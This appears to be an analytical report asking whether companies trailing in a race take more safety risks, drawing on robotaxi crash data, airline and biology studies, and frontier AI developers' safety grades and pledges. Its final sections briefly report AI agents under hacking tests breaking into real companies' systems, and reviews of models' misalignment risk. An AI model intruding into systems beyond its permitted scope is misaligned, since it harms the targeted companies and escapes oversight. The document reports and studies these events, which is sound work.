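Waymo produced this comparison, and its choices affect the result. It raises the human injury rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's. The human figures also leave out freeways.

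Peer-reviewed studies agree, including two by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, that are summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The earlier study, of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, found an injury rate 80% below that of human drivers. The latest figure is 82%, so Waymo's record was already good when its fleet was small. The later study, of 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Di Lillo and colleagues also found large reductions, using insurance claims instead of crash reports.

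David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative disagrees, writing in a Bloomberg article quoted by Fortune (2026) that nobody can say yet whether robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers on similar trips. He has a point about minor crashes, which people often don't report, and about companies that have driven few miles. But the evidence on injuries in Waymo's cars is now strong.

No other company has enough miles for a comparison like this. Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so the reports alone can't give a rate for Zoox, Avride, Aurora, Argo or Motional. For the others, only a rough comparison of all reported crashes is possible:

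| Fleet and period | Person supervising in the car | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, September 2016 to March 2018 | Yes | 37 | About 3 million | 12 | 9–17 |
| GM (Cruise), California, 2017 | Yes | 22 | 132,000 | 167 | 104–252 |
| Waymo, California, 2017 | Yes | 3 | Just over 350,000 | 9 | 2–25 |
| Tesla, June 2025 to February 2026 | Nearly always, in the passenger seat | 14 | About 800,000 | 17.5 | 10–29 |
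| Tesla, to September 2026 | No | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 12 | 8–18 |
| Waymo, June 2025 to April 2026 | No | 648 | About 116 million | 5.6 | 5.2–6.0 |

The ranges allow only for chance, not for errors in the mileage. Uber's mileage is an estimate from its weekly totals, and Waymo's for 2025–26 comes from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The first three rows also predate the federal reporting order, so they are only roughly comparable with the last three.

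The way collisions are counted can greatly change the rate. Robbie Miller's figure for the same Uber fleet, one collision every 15,000 miles, would give about 67 per million miles instead of 12.

Tesla's driverless cars have about twice Waymo's rate of reported crashes. Tesla drives mainly in Texas and Florida, so its roads may explain part of the gap, but Waymo's record in Austin suggests that they don't explain all of it. Waymo had 74 of its 648 crashes there. Its published totals imply that it drove somewhere between 11 and 17 million miles in the city over that period, or between four and seven crashes per million. (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* allots Austin only 7.3 million miles, which would give ten. But it divides the miles by each city's share of Waymo's past driving, and Austin was growing unusually fast.)

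Most of these crashes were minor. Loynds lists a Tesla that touched an SUV at 0.4 mph and others that hit poles and dumpsters, but also one that collided with a car at 53 mph. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A company could therefore have twice as many crashes as its rival and still injure fewer people.

Tesla's driverless crash rate probably fell by more than half as its mileage grew, although some of that could be luck. The first nine crashes came in roughly 380,000 miles, or about 24 per million miles, and the next fifteen in roughly 1.6 million, or about nine per million. Motorhead argues that Tesla's robotaxis are becoming less safe, because driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster than crashes did.

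Comparisons with human drivers have also been unreliable. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) explains that Tesla's crash rate, based on 14 early crashes, appears to be nearly nine times the human rate if the human rate includes only crashes recorded by police, and about 3.5 times if it also includes unreported ones.

### How little a small fleet's rate shows

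Tesla's first figures show how uncertain a small fleet's crash rate can be. By autumn 2025 its cars had reported four crashes in 250,000 miles, or 16 per million. If their true rate had matched Waymo's 5.6 per million, they would have had 1.4 crashes on average over that distance. The chance of four or more would have been about 5%, which is unlikely but plausible.

By the same calculation, Tesla would have had only a 2.5% chance of four or more crashes if its true rate had been 4.4 per million, and only a 2.5% chance of four or fewer if the rate had been 41. Any rate from 4.4 to 41 was therefore reasonably consistent with the evidence, and the top of that range is more than nine times the bottom.

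Injuries are rarer, so measuring their rate takes even more miles. Motorhead counts one injury crash among Tesla's driverless cars to September 2026, or about 0.5 per million miles. The true rate could be between almost zero and 2.8, a range that includes Waymo's rate. Loynds also mentions a minor injury in a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, in Austin. If that was a second driverless case before the end of September, the upper limit would rise to 3.6. That is above Waymo's estimate of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin, so Tesla's cars would no longer look clearly safer than people.

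Two million miles of driving provide almost no evidence about the risk of serious injury, because a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have about a 66% chance of driving that far without a serious injury.

### The companies compared

The trailing companies behaved very differently from one another. Uber took a safety shortcut, Cruise probably did and Tesla may have, while Motional and Aurora delayed their launches and Argo closed. Waymo, the leader, probably took one too. Being behind is therefore a poor predictor of what a company will do, at least without knowing how far behind it was, how much money it had and who was running it. The companies with no known shortcuts are also the ones that outsiders have examined least.

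| Company | Position | Documented corners | Evidence of competitive motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Far behind Waymo | Went from two people in each test car to one | Circumstantial; managers also feared cancellation | Killed a pedestrian in 2018; sold the unit in 2020 |
| Cruise | Ahead on paid driverless rides in San Francisco; behind Waymo in experience | Kept its fleet running after the 2023 crash without a fix | Thin: the timing of its expansion and one anonymous remark | Lost its permits in 2023; GM ended funding in 2024 |
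| Waymo | Leader on most measures | Probable: refused to pause around school hours in Austin | None beyond Tesla's presence in the city | Largest US service; several recalls and a California freeway ban |
| Tesla | Behind nationally; about level in Austin by October 2026 | None proven; questions over removing monitors and ending the night curfew | Musk's public rivalry with Waymo, not tied to any decision | Expanding quickly; 43 reported crashes to September 2026 |
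| Zoox | Far behind | Disputed: certified its own vehicle without an exemption | None known | Small service; several recalls |
| Aurora | No driverless service in 2020 | None known | None known | Chose trucks first; driverless since 2025 |
| Argo AI | Behind Waymo and Cruise in 2022 | None known | None known | Closed in October 2022 |
| Motional | No public driverless service in 2024 | None known | None known | Paused in 2024; later made a deal with Uber |

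## Other explanations for the robotaxi pattern

Uber and Cruise could have failed, and Waymo could have outlasted them, even if nobody at the three companies cared who was ahead. At least five other causes could produce the same pattern: a company's culture and founders, its owner's money and patience, the rules where it tests, the quality of its technology, and crashes that push it down the ranking. Each of these explanations predicts something that an explanation based on race position does not.

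### Culture and founders

If culture or founders explain the safety record, a company's conduct should change when its leaders change, but not when its rank in the race does. A badly managed company should also neglect precautions that take almost no time or money, whereas a company racing to catch up has a reason to drop only the precautions that slow it down.

Uber's neglect of several cheap safety measures looks like bad management rather than haste. The company rarely watched its recordings of drivers and applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically. According to the NTSB, the driver in the Tempe crash had never taken any of the tests the policy called for. Nobody asked her to take one after the crash either, although her supervisor arrived at the scene immediately.

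It is harder to blame particular leaders. Levandowski had left by the time Uber went from two people in each car to one. Eric Meyhofer was in charge both then and when Uber went back to two. Business Insider reported in November 2018 that most of his senior team had also stayed, and employees alleged that the unit's culture hadn't really changed. If they were right, neither leadership nor culture explains why Uber became more careful.

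Cruise's leadership changed in November 2023, when Kyle Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and the company later returned to the road with people at the wheel. But California had suspended its driverless permits in October 2023, so Cruise would have had to change its conduct there under any leader.

A company's culture may also depend partly on its position in the race. Employees who hear for years that they are losing may start to treat safety staff as obstacles. To show that culture was a separate cause, researchers would need evidence that it existed before the company fell behind.

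### Money and patience

Pacheco said Waymo could afford to go slowly because Google had plenty of cash. If money explains the pattern, we should expect a leader whose owner is losing patience to take more risks, and a well-funded trailing company to be careful.

Airlines are a better test of this than robotaxi companies because there are more of them and they publish their finances. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (roughly the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year. She adjusted for the number and length of its flights, its experience, and whether it flew abroad or in Alaska.

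A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise (coefficient −0.969, standard error 0.537) and is just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

Rose then compared each airline only with itself in other years, and the estimated effect became larger and more precise. Because this comparison removes permanent differences between airlines, the result is evidence that the effect didn't arise only from some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety. A change of managers could still have affected both, though.

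The effect seems strongest at smaller airlines, and there is no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Rose suggests that big airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely.

Her measure doesn't apply directly to robotaxis, because the leader loses money too. The relevant measure is how long the owner will keep paying, but that doesn't explain much either. Cruise and Zoox both had rich owners, yet Zoox paused its driverless cars after a crash and Cruise didn't.

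Peter Madsen, who teaches management at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its financial target. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that the airline's results were above or below the target. Madsen's data covered 915 accidents, and he found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

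So an airline doing very badly may be safer than one just short of its target. Weightlifters likewise took the most risk in the middle of the field, but what matters here is the company's own target rather than its rank among rivals. Uber's planned demonstration for its new chief executive and Cruise's revenue goal were such targets. Waymo also has one, a million rides a week, so by this account the leader could take more safety risks too.

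Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to hit a target. He thinks "people will take risks to achieve goals, even if they don't realize it". If he is right, the lack of a memo attributing Uber's decisions to competition with Waymo is weaker evidence against a competitive motive than it seems, and equally weak evidence against the other motives.

### The rules where a company tests

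If local rules explain the pattern, the same company should take fewer precautions where regulators are lenient, whether it is leading or trailing. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, contrasts California, which wrote rules specifically for robotaxis, with Arizona, which applied its existing ride-hailing rules.

Uber's experience fits this explanation. It was behind Waymo in both California and Arizona, but the two states regulated it differently. California regulators quickly stopped its testing in San Francisco after one of its cars ran a red light in December 2016. Morris reported that Arizona officials took no such action despite repeated warning signs, and the NTSB later listed the state's insufficient oversight as a factor in the Tempe crash.

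But Waymo also tested in Arizona, and Cruise kept its fleet running after a serious crash in California. Companies also choose where to test. If a trailing company picks a lenient state because it is in a hurry, the state's rules are one way its position affects safety, not a separate cause.

A better test would compare Uber's own sites. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber was testing in Tempe, Scottsdale, San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Toronto. If pressure to catch up led it to remove the second person, it would probably have done so everywhere at about the same time. If local rules mattered more, it would probably have kept two people for longer in the stricter places. The comparison could start with a report in the NTSB's public docket that covers Uber's operations in Tempe, San Francisco, Pittsburgh, Toronto and other places.

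Places also differ in ways unrelated to their rules, as GM argued about San Francisco's busy streets. Rose found that Alaskan airlines had about 3.5 times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, presumably because of Alaska's climate and difficult flying conditions.

### Worse technology

A company with worse software will have more crashes even if it takes the same precautions as its rivals. Uber's goal was 13 miles per intervention, while GM managed 1,200 and Waymo more than 5,500 in California in 2017, according to Business Insider.

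If safety drivers at all three companies were equally attentive and missed a hypothetical one in every 10,000 needed interventions, a car that needed help every 13 miles would go 130,000 miles between misses. Uber's fleet was covering that distance in less than two weeks. A car that needed help every 1,200 miles would go 12 million miles between misses, and one that needed it every 5,500 miles would go 55 million. The companies counted interventions differently, so the real gap was smaller, and most misses would hurt nobody. But equally careful companies could still have very different crash records.

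Worse technology could explain why one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone and none of Waymo's did, but not why Uber removed the second safety operator from its cars, because a second operator is more useful when the software is bad.

Poor technology can also result from cutting corners. One engineer told Business Insider that Uber's simulation testing had been "almost nonexistent" before the crash, and others said each team ran its track tests in its own way. More testing might have found some of the faults before the cars reached public roads. Uber had begun to address the lack of simulation testing by hiring a specialist in February 2018, a month before Herzberg's death.

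The effect of a company's technology is especially hard to separate from the effect of its position in the race, since companies are often behind because their cars drive badly. Trailing companies will then tend to have worse crash records even if being behind has no effect on how careful they are. Only comparing companies' decisions, instead of their crash records, can avoid this problem.

### Crashes that change the ranking

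Suppose three companies are level and equally careful, and two of them have serious crashes through bad luck. Regulators suspend both. A year later, the two companies with bad safety records trail the one with a clean record, even though their positions in the race had no effect on how any of them behaved.

Something like this probably shaped Cruise's reputation, because people who remember it as a desperate laggard may be thinking of its position after the crash. Uber's own documents, however, show that it was well behind before the Tempe crash.

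Rose faced the same problem with airlines, since the cost of an accident can turn a profitable year into a bad one. She dealt with it by using the previous year's profits.

### Competition and care in structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) separates several of these causes by studying researchers who race to be first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public database records how long each team spent on a structure after collecting its data and how well the published structure fits those data. A team that fears losing the race can publish sooner by accepting somewhat lower quality.

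They predicted how often other scientists would cite each of 20,434 structures, using only what was known about the protein beforehand. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with those at the 10th. Among teams that compete to publish, the higher-ranked proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to attract rival teams, up from about 6% for the lower-ranked ones. Teams finished the higher-ranked structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

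Hill and Stein then checked whether something other than competition could explain this:

| Other explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Careless scientists choose important proteins | Compare projects led by the same scientist | Quality gap falls from 0.7 to about 0.5 standard deviations; the difference in speed is no longer significant |
| Important proteins are harder to solve | Adjust for the size of the molecule | Quality gap shrinks by about 10% |
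| Important proteins differ in some unmeasured way | Compare with publicly funded groups that care less about publishing first | A gap of about 0.4 remains |
| Competition and haste share some hidden cause | Randomly tell 309 biologists that a rival is likely or unlikely | They plan to take 11 months instead of 17, and score 3.4% lower on a list of quality checks |

The first check addresses the equivalent of the culture explanation, and the second the equivalent of worse technology. Competition still mattered after both checks. Hill and Stein also ran the survey in other sciences, with 8,237 responses in total, and competition shortened the planned time in every field.

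This is good evidence that competition makes people rush, but little evidence that trailing teams rush more than leading ones. In Hill and Stein's model, no team can see whether it is ahead, so every team hurries. If robotaxi companies behave the same way, Waymo should also have become less careful as competition increased. Its refusal to pause in Austin would fit that explanation better than the claim that only trailing companies cut corners. However, Waymo restricted its cars several times the following spring, when Tesla was a stronger rival.

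The survey is also limited because only about one in ten of the biologists invited gave complete answers, and they reported what they would do, not what they had done. The effect on quality checks was small compared with the effect on speed. People may also be more willing to rush a protein structure than a robotaxi, because a bad structure may waste other scientists' time but can't cause a crash.

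### How much three selected cases can show

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the Uber, Cruise and Waymo records might strengthen the case that a company's position in the race affects how much risk it takes. Suppose someone starts with even odds that it does. Suppose also that Uber's record is twice as likely if position matters as if it doesn't, Cruise's is 1.2 times as likely, and Waymo's is 1.5 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios raises the odds to 3.6 to 1, or a 78% chance that position matters.

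The calculation assumes that nobody chose the three companies because they fit the pattern, but Uber and Cruise are famous because of their crashes. If correcting for this reduces the ratios to 1.2, 1.05 and 1.1, the odds rise only to about 1.4 to 1, or 58%. If it reduces all three ratios to 1, the three cases don't change the odds.

The less famous companies should count as well. Suppose the restraint Zoox showed is 0.8 times as likely if position matters as if it doesn't, and the same ratio applies separately to Motional and Aurora. Even with the original ratios for the other three companies, including these three lowers the odds that position matters to about 1.8 to 1, and the probability from 78% to 65%.

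Waymo's ratio may also overstate its caution, because its slow growth could have had other causes. Aman Nalavade, one of its product managers, told Meyer that Waymo scaled responsibly because "it's bad business to overrun supply". That is a commercial reason, which a company could have whether it was leading or trailing.

Starting from even odds also favours position, because it gives position alone the same initial chance as all the other explanations combined. If position and the five alternatives each start with a one-in-six chance, and the three records are 3.6 times as likely under position as under any of the others, position ends up at 42%. This calculation assumes that only one explanation is true, though several could easily be true at once.

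### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The most useful evidence would show how a company behaved before and after its rank changed for reasons outside its control. Waymo's lead in San Francisco grew suddenly in October 2023, when California suspended Cruise. If a lead makes a company careful, Waymo should have become more careful there in the following months. It might have tested longer before opening new areas, for example, or assigned fewer cars to each remote worker.

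But Waymo had also just seen a rival lose its permits over a single crash, which could have made it more careful everywhere. Researchers could allow for that by comparing San Francisco with Phoenix, where Waymo already had an established driverless service. They would still have to account for the extra attention from California's regulators.

Tesla's arrival in Austin in June 2025 changed Waymo's position in the other direction. Researchers could compare Waymo's later decisions in Austin with its decisions in cities Tesla hadn't entered. They would need to focus on local decisions, such as operating hours and service areas, because a software release usually affects the whole fleet.

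Other comparisons would test the remaining explanations:

| Comparison | If position drives risk-taking | If the other explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Same company and rank, new leaders | Little change | Conduct changes with the leaders |
| Same company and rank, smaller budget | Little change | The company drops expensive precautions |
| Same company, strict and lenient states | Similar precautions in both | Fewer precautions in the lenient state |
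| Leader and laggard, judged by decisions instead of crashes | The laggard drops more precautions | No difference, if worse technology explains the crashes |
| Companies before any of them has a serious crash | Those already behind drop more precautions | No difference, if crashes create the laggards |

These comparisons require records that companies rarely publish: the number of people in each test car by site and month, the tests each software release had to pass, the workload of remote staff, and the minutes of meetings where managers approved a launch. Lawsuits and federal investigations have made some of Uber's and Cruise's records public. Waymo's and Tesla's records are just as important, because studying only companies that had disasters would repeat the selection problem.

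Studying decisions would also provide more data. Rose had data on nearly 1,000 accidents, and the robotaxi industry has had far fewer serious ones. But if eight companies each made ten recorded decisions a year about releases, staffing or new service areas, researchers would have 400 decisions after five years. Decisions by the same company wouldn't be independent of one another, but researchers could still learn much more about position from 400 of them than from two famous crashes.

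## Whether frontier AI developers follow the same pattern

No published document shows a robotaxi manager giving a competitor as the reason for dropping a precaution. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models), has published a document in which it gives competitors as the reason for dropping one of its own precautions. Anthropic was near the front of the race at the time, so the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety in AI concerns a leader. However, trailing developers get much lower grades on safety scorecards, which seems to suggest that they take more risks.

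### Who is ahead in December 2026

Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4) have the most capable public models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are behind them, as are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, Chinese laboratories known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leaders.

The order among the top three is less certain. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra is older than OpenAI's current model. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%, so one release can evidently double a company's score.

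Rankings also go out of date quickly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute used the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, to help choose which companies to grade. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but it released a new model, V4, after the cut-off. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the best evaluators are finding it harder to keep up.

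A company's public models are also an incomplete guide to its position. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's models as of mid-July, including an internal one, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so a rival looking only at released models would have underestimated Anthropic. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is therefore clearer than any ranking within either group.

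### What the safety grades show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave letter grades, which the institute averaged on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. One of the experts, Robert Trager, co-authored two of the race models, those of Emery-Xu and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues.

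| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Information sharing | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | B- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | D | D |
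| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | D | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | D- | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | D- | Not graded |

The three leaders average 2.3 and the other six average 0.75, which fits the popular claim about laggards. But the experts worked mainly from public information, and the institute concedes that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It also sent every company a survey. All three leaders answered, as did Meta and Z.ai, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

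The gap remains without the grade for information sharing. The other five letter grades average about 2.1 for the leaders and about 0.4 for the rest. Leaving out that grade only partly corrects for differences in disclosure, since a company that publishes no risk assessment will also get a poor grade for risk assessment.

The grade for current harms depends less on what companies write about themselves, because it includes safety benchmarks run by outsiders. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google. These two Chinese companies therefore look far worse than the leaders on documentation but only slightly worse on measured results. The grade also covers privacy and military work, so it doesn't measure only how the models behave.

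A newer comparison is less favourable to trailing developers. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a December test of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The developers' place in the race may not be the reason. Any company that releases a model openly gives up some control, because it can't monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers. Position could still matter indirectly if trailing companies release their models openly because they can't win paying customers any other way.

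Meta and xAI are both American, well funded and behind, yet Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index between winter and summer, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. This suggests that a company's position in the race doesn't by itself determine how careful it is. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or that dangerous test results would affect its decision to release a model. xAI is therefore the closest counterpart in AI to the reckless trailing company in the robotaxi race, but the index doesn't show that being behind caused its neglect of safety.

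### Who gets to look inside

All three leaders got a C+ for risk assessment, which covers a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities and those it lets outsiders run before release. OpenAI ranked first within that grade because it ran more kinds of tests and used a wider range of outside testers.

The time a company gives those testers would be a good measure of what it will sacrifice for safety, since every extra week delays the release. The Future of Life Institute's survey included six questions about testing before release, but the four companies that didn't reply were all laggards, so the answers can't show whether laggards allow less time. A June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary framework that would give the US government its own access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto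 AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Anthropic went further in one respect in October, when it gave six METR employees nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, plus company hardware and office space. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the best grade for sharing information, but competition still limited what the public could learn about safety there.

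This openness also exposes the leaders to more criticism. METR has found weaknesses in each of its reviews of Anthropic, which readers can quote, and a laboratory that allows no outside review avoids this. Similarly, much of the evidence against Waymo comes from its own detailed reports and recall filings.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

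The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

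The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for the most capable AI, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such AI make a strong argument that theft of its model wouldn't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a powerful state backed the thieves. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on that kind of security. An appendix adds commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standard.

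Anthropic's old promise to pause didn't depend on what other developers did. Under the new policy, Anthropic doesn't have to meet the stricter standard if a rival is careless, but it still has to follow its own plan.

Anthropic's policy change is better evidence, by the conditions for a fair test, than any decision by a robotaxi company. Anthropic was already in the leading group, the change is specific and dated, and the company says that rivalry caused it. But Anthropic gave up a promise rather than a safeguard already in use, and it maintains that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Whether it has compromised on safety depends on what it does when the old policy would have required a pause.

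That time may be close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Anthropic's timing doesn't fit the theory that trailing companies take more safety risks. It made its strictest promise in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model, and withdrew it after becoming one of the leading developers. One explanation is that the promise required little of Anthropic in 2023 because the dangerous capability levels were far off. Waymo may have behaved similarly when it restricted driving on flooded roads, which affects few trips, but refused to stop serving Austin during school hours.

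Critics see the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy inside Anthropic but wasn't there when it made the original promises, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and public goals work better. His view is easier to defend as advice for writing a first policy than as a reason to withdraw one people had relied on.

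The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that voluntary safeguards are eroding before governments have anything durable to replace them. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published safety framework to weaken, so counting retreats will make the leaders look worse because they had promised more.

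### Reviews, incidents and a public accusation

In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report didn't adequately support it.

In October METR turned to misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They attributed the low risk less to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact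 any part of it, but did neither.

If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, a clean safety record so far is little evidence of the company's caution, much as Waymo's lack of deaths was little evidence of its caution in 2018. In that case, the risk could also grow with the next release, even if the company changed nothing else.

The year's worst public incident happened at OpenAI, another leader. In July 2026, AI agents that it was testing for hacking ability broke into another company's systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).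 Google and Meta have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Like robotaxi crashes, these incidents don't show which precaution a company skipped or whether it was in a hurry. The lack of similar reports from other laboratories could mean that they were more careful, ran fewer tests of this kind or kept quiet. The lawsuit may eventually provide evidence, as Waymo's case against Uber did by making managers' messages public.

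On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

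Anthropic says it has started a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to show careful development could succeed commercially and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Meta's better grades and more detailed safety framework might be signs of such a race, but xAI's decline isn't.

The statement doesn't compare Anthropic's precautions with other developers'. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, signed the statement four months after the institute ranked Anthropic first. David Krueger, one of the institute's seven graders, also signed. These positions are compatible, because Anthropic's C+ could be the best grade and still be too low for work this dangerous.

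A leading company can also be more dangerous than a less careful trailing one because its models can do more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, only the winner's safety level matters, however reckless the losers are.

### Four differences between the two races

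Whether evidence about robotaxis applies to AI depends on four conditions that change what the race models predict.

| Condition | Robotaxis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| How close the leaders are | Waymo is far ahead nationally and about level with Tesla in Austin | Three companies are near the front, with others some months behind |
| How much the winner gains | Several companies can share a city | Potentially much more, if AI speeds up AI research |
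| Whether harm stays with the company that causes it | A crash harms bystanders, but the commercial damage falls mainly on one company | This is also true of ordinary accidents, but a catastrophe would harm everyone |
| Whether a regulator can stop one company | California suspended Cruise and banned Waymo from freeways | Washington suspended an Anthropic model, but it can't recall downloaded models or license foreign laboratories |

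The AI race is closer, which puts more pressure on its leaders. Waymo has had long periods with a safe lead, and in that situation the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that the leader will take full precautions. As far as outsiders can tell, no AI company has had that kind of lead in 2026. Even a score twice as high as a rival's on one test may represent only a few months of progress. For a leader under pressure, the model predicts fewer precautions as the gap closes, and Anthropic's change of policy fits this prediction.

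If companies can't see each other's unreleased AI systems, the version of the race model with private information applies, and a company that knows its own systems are weak has reason to take more risk.

A bigger prize makes every competitor more willing to take risks. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public, about 12 times Waymo's $126 billion valuation. This shows how big the prize is in AI, but not how much of it goes to the winner. The winner's share may depend on whether AI can take over improving AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes evidence that AI has dramatically sped up development at Anthropic, and less alarming evidence of the same at OpenAI. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, a small lead could become permanent, and even a company far behind would have a reason to take risks now. If rivals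 can keep copying the leader, they lose less by coming second.

Roussel and colleagues represent the advantage of winning with a number from 0 (no special advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). As this number falls, a smaller risk of catastrophe is enough to make both sides pause.

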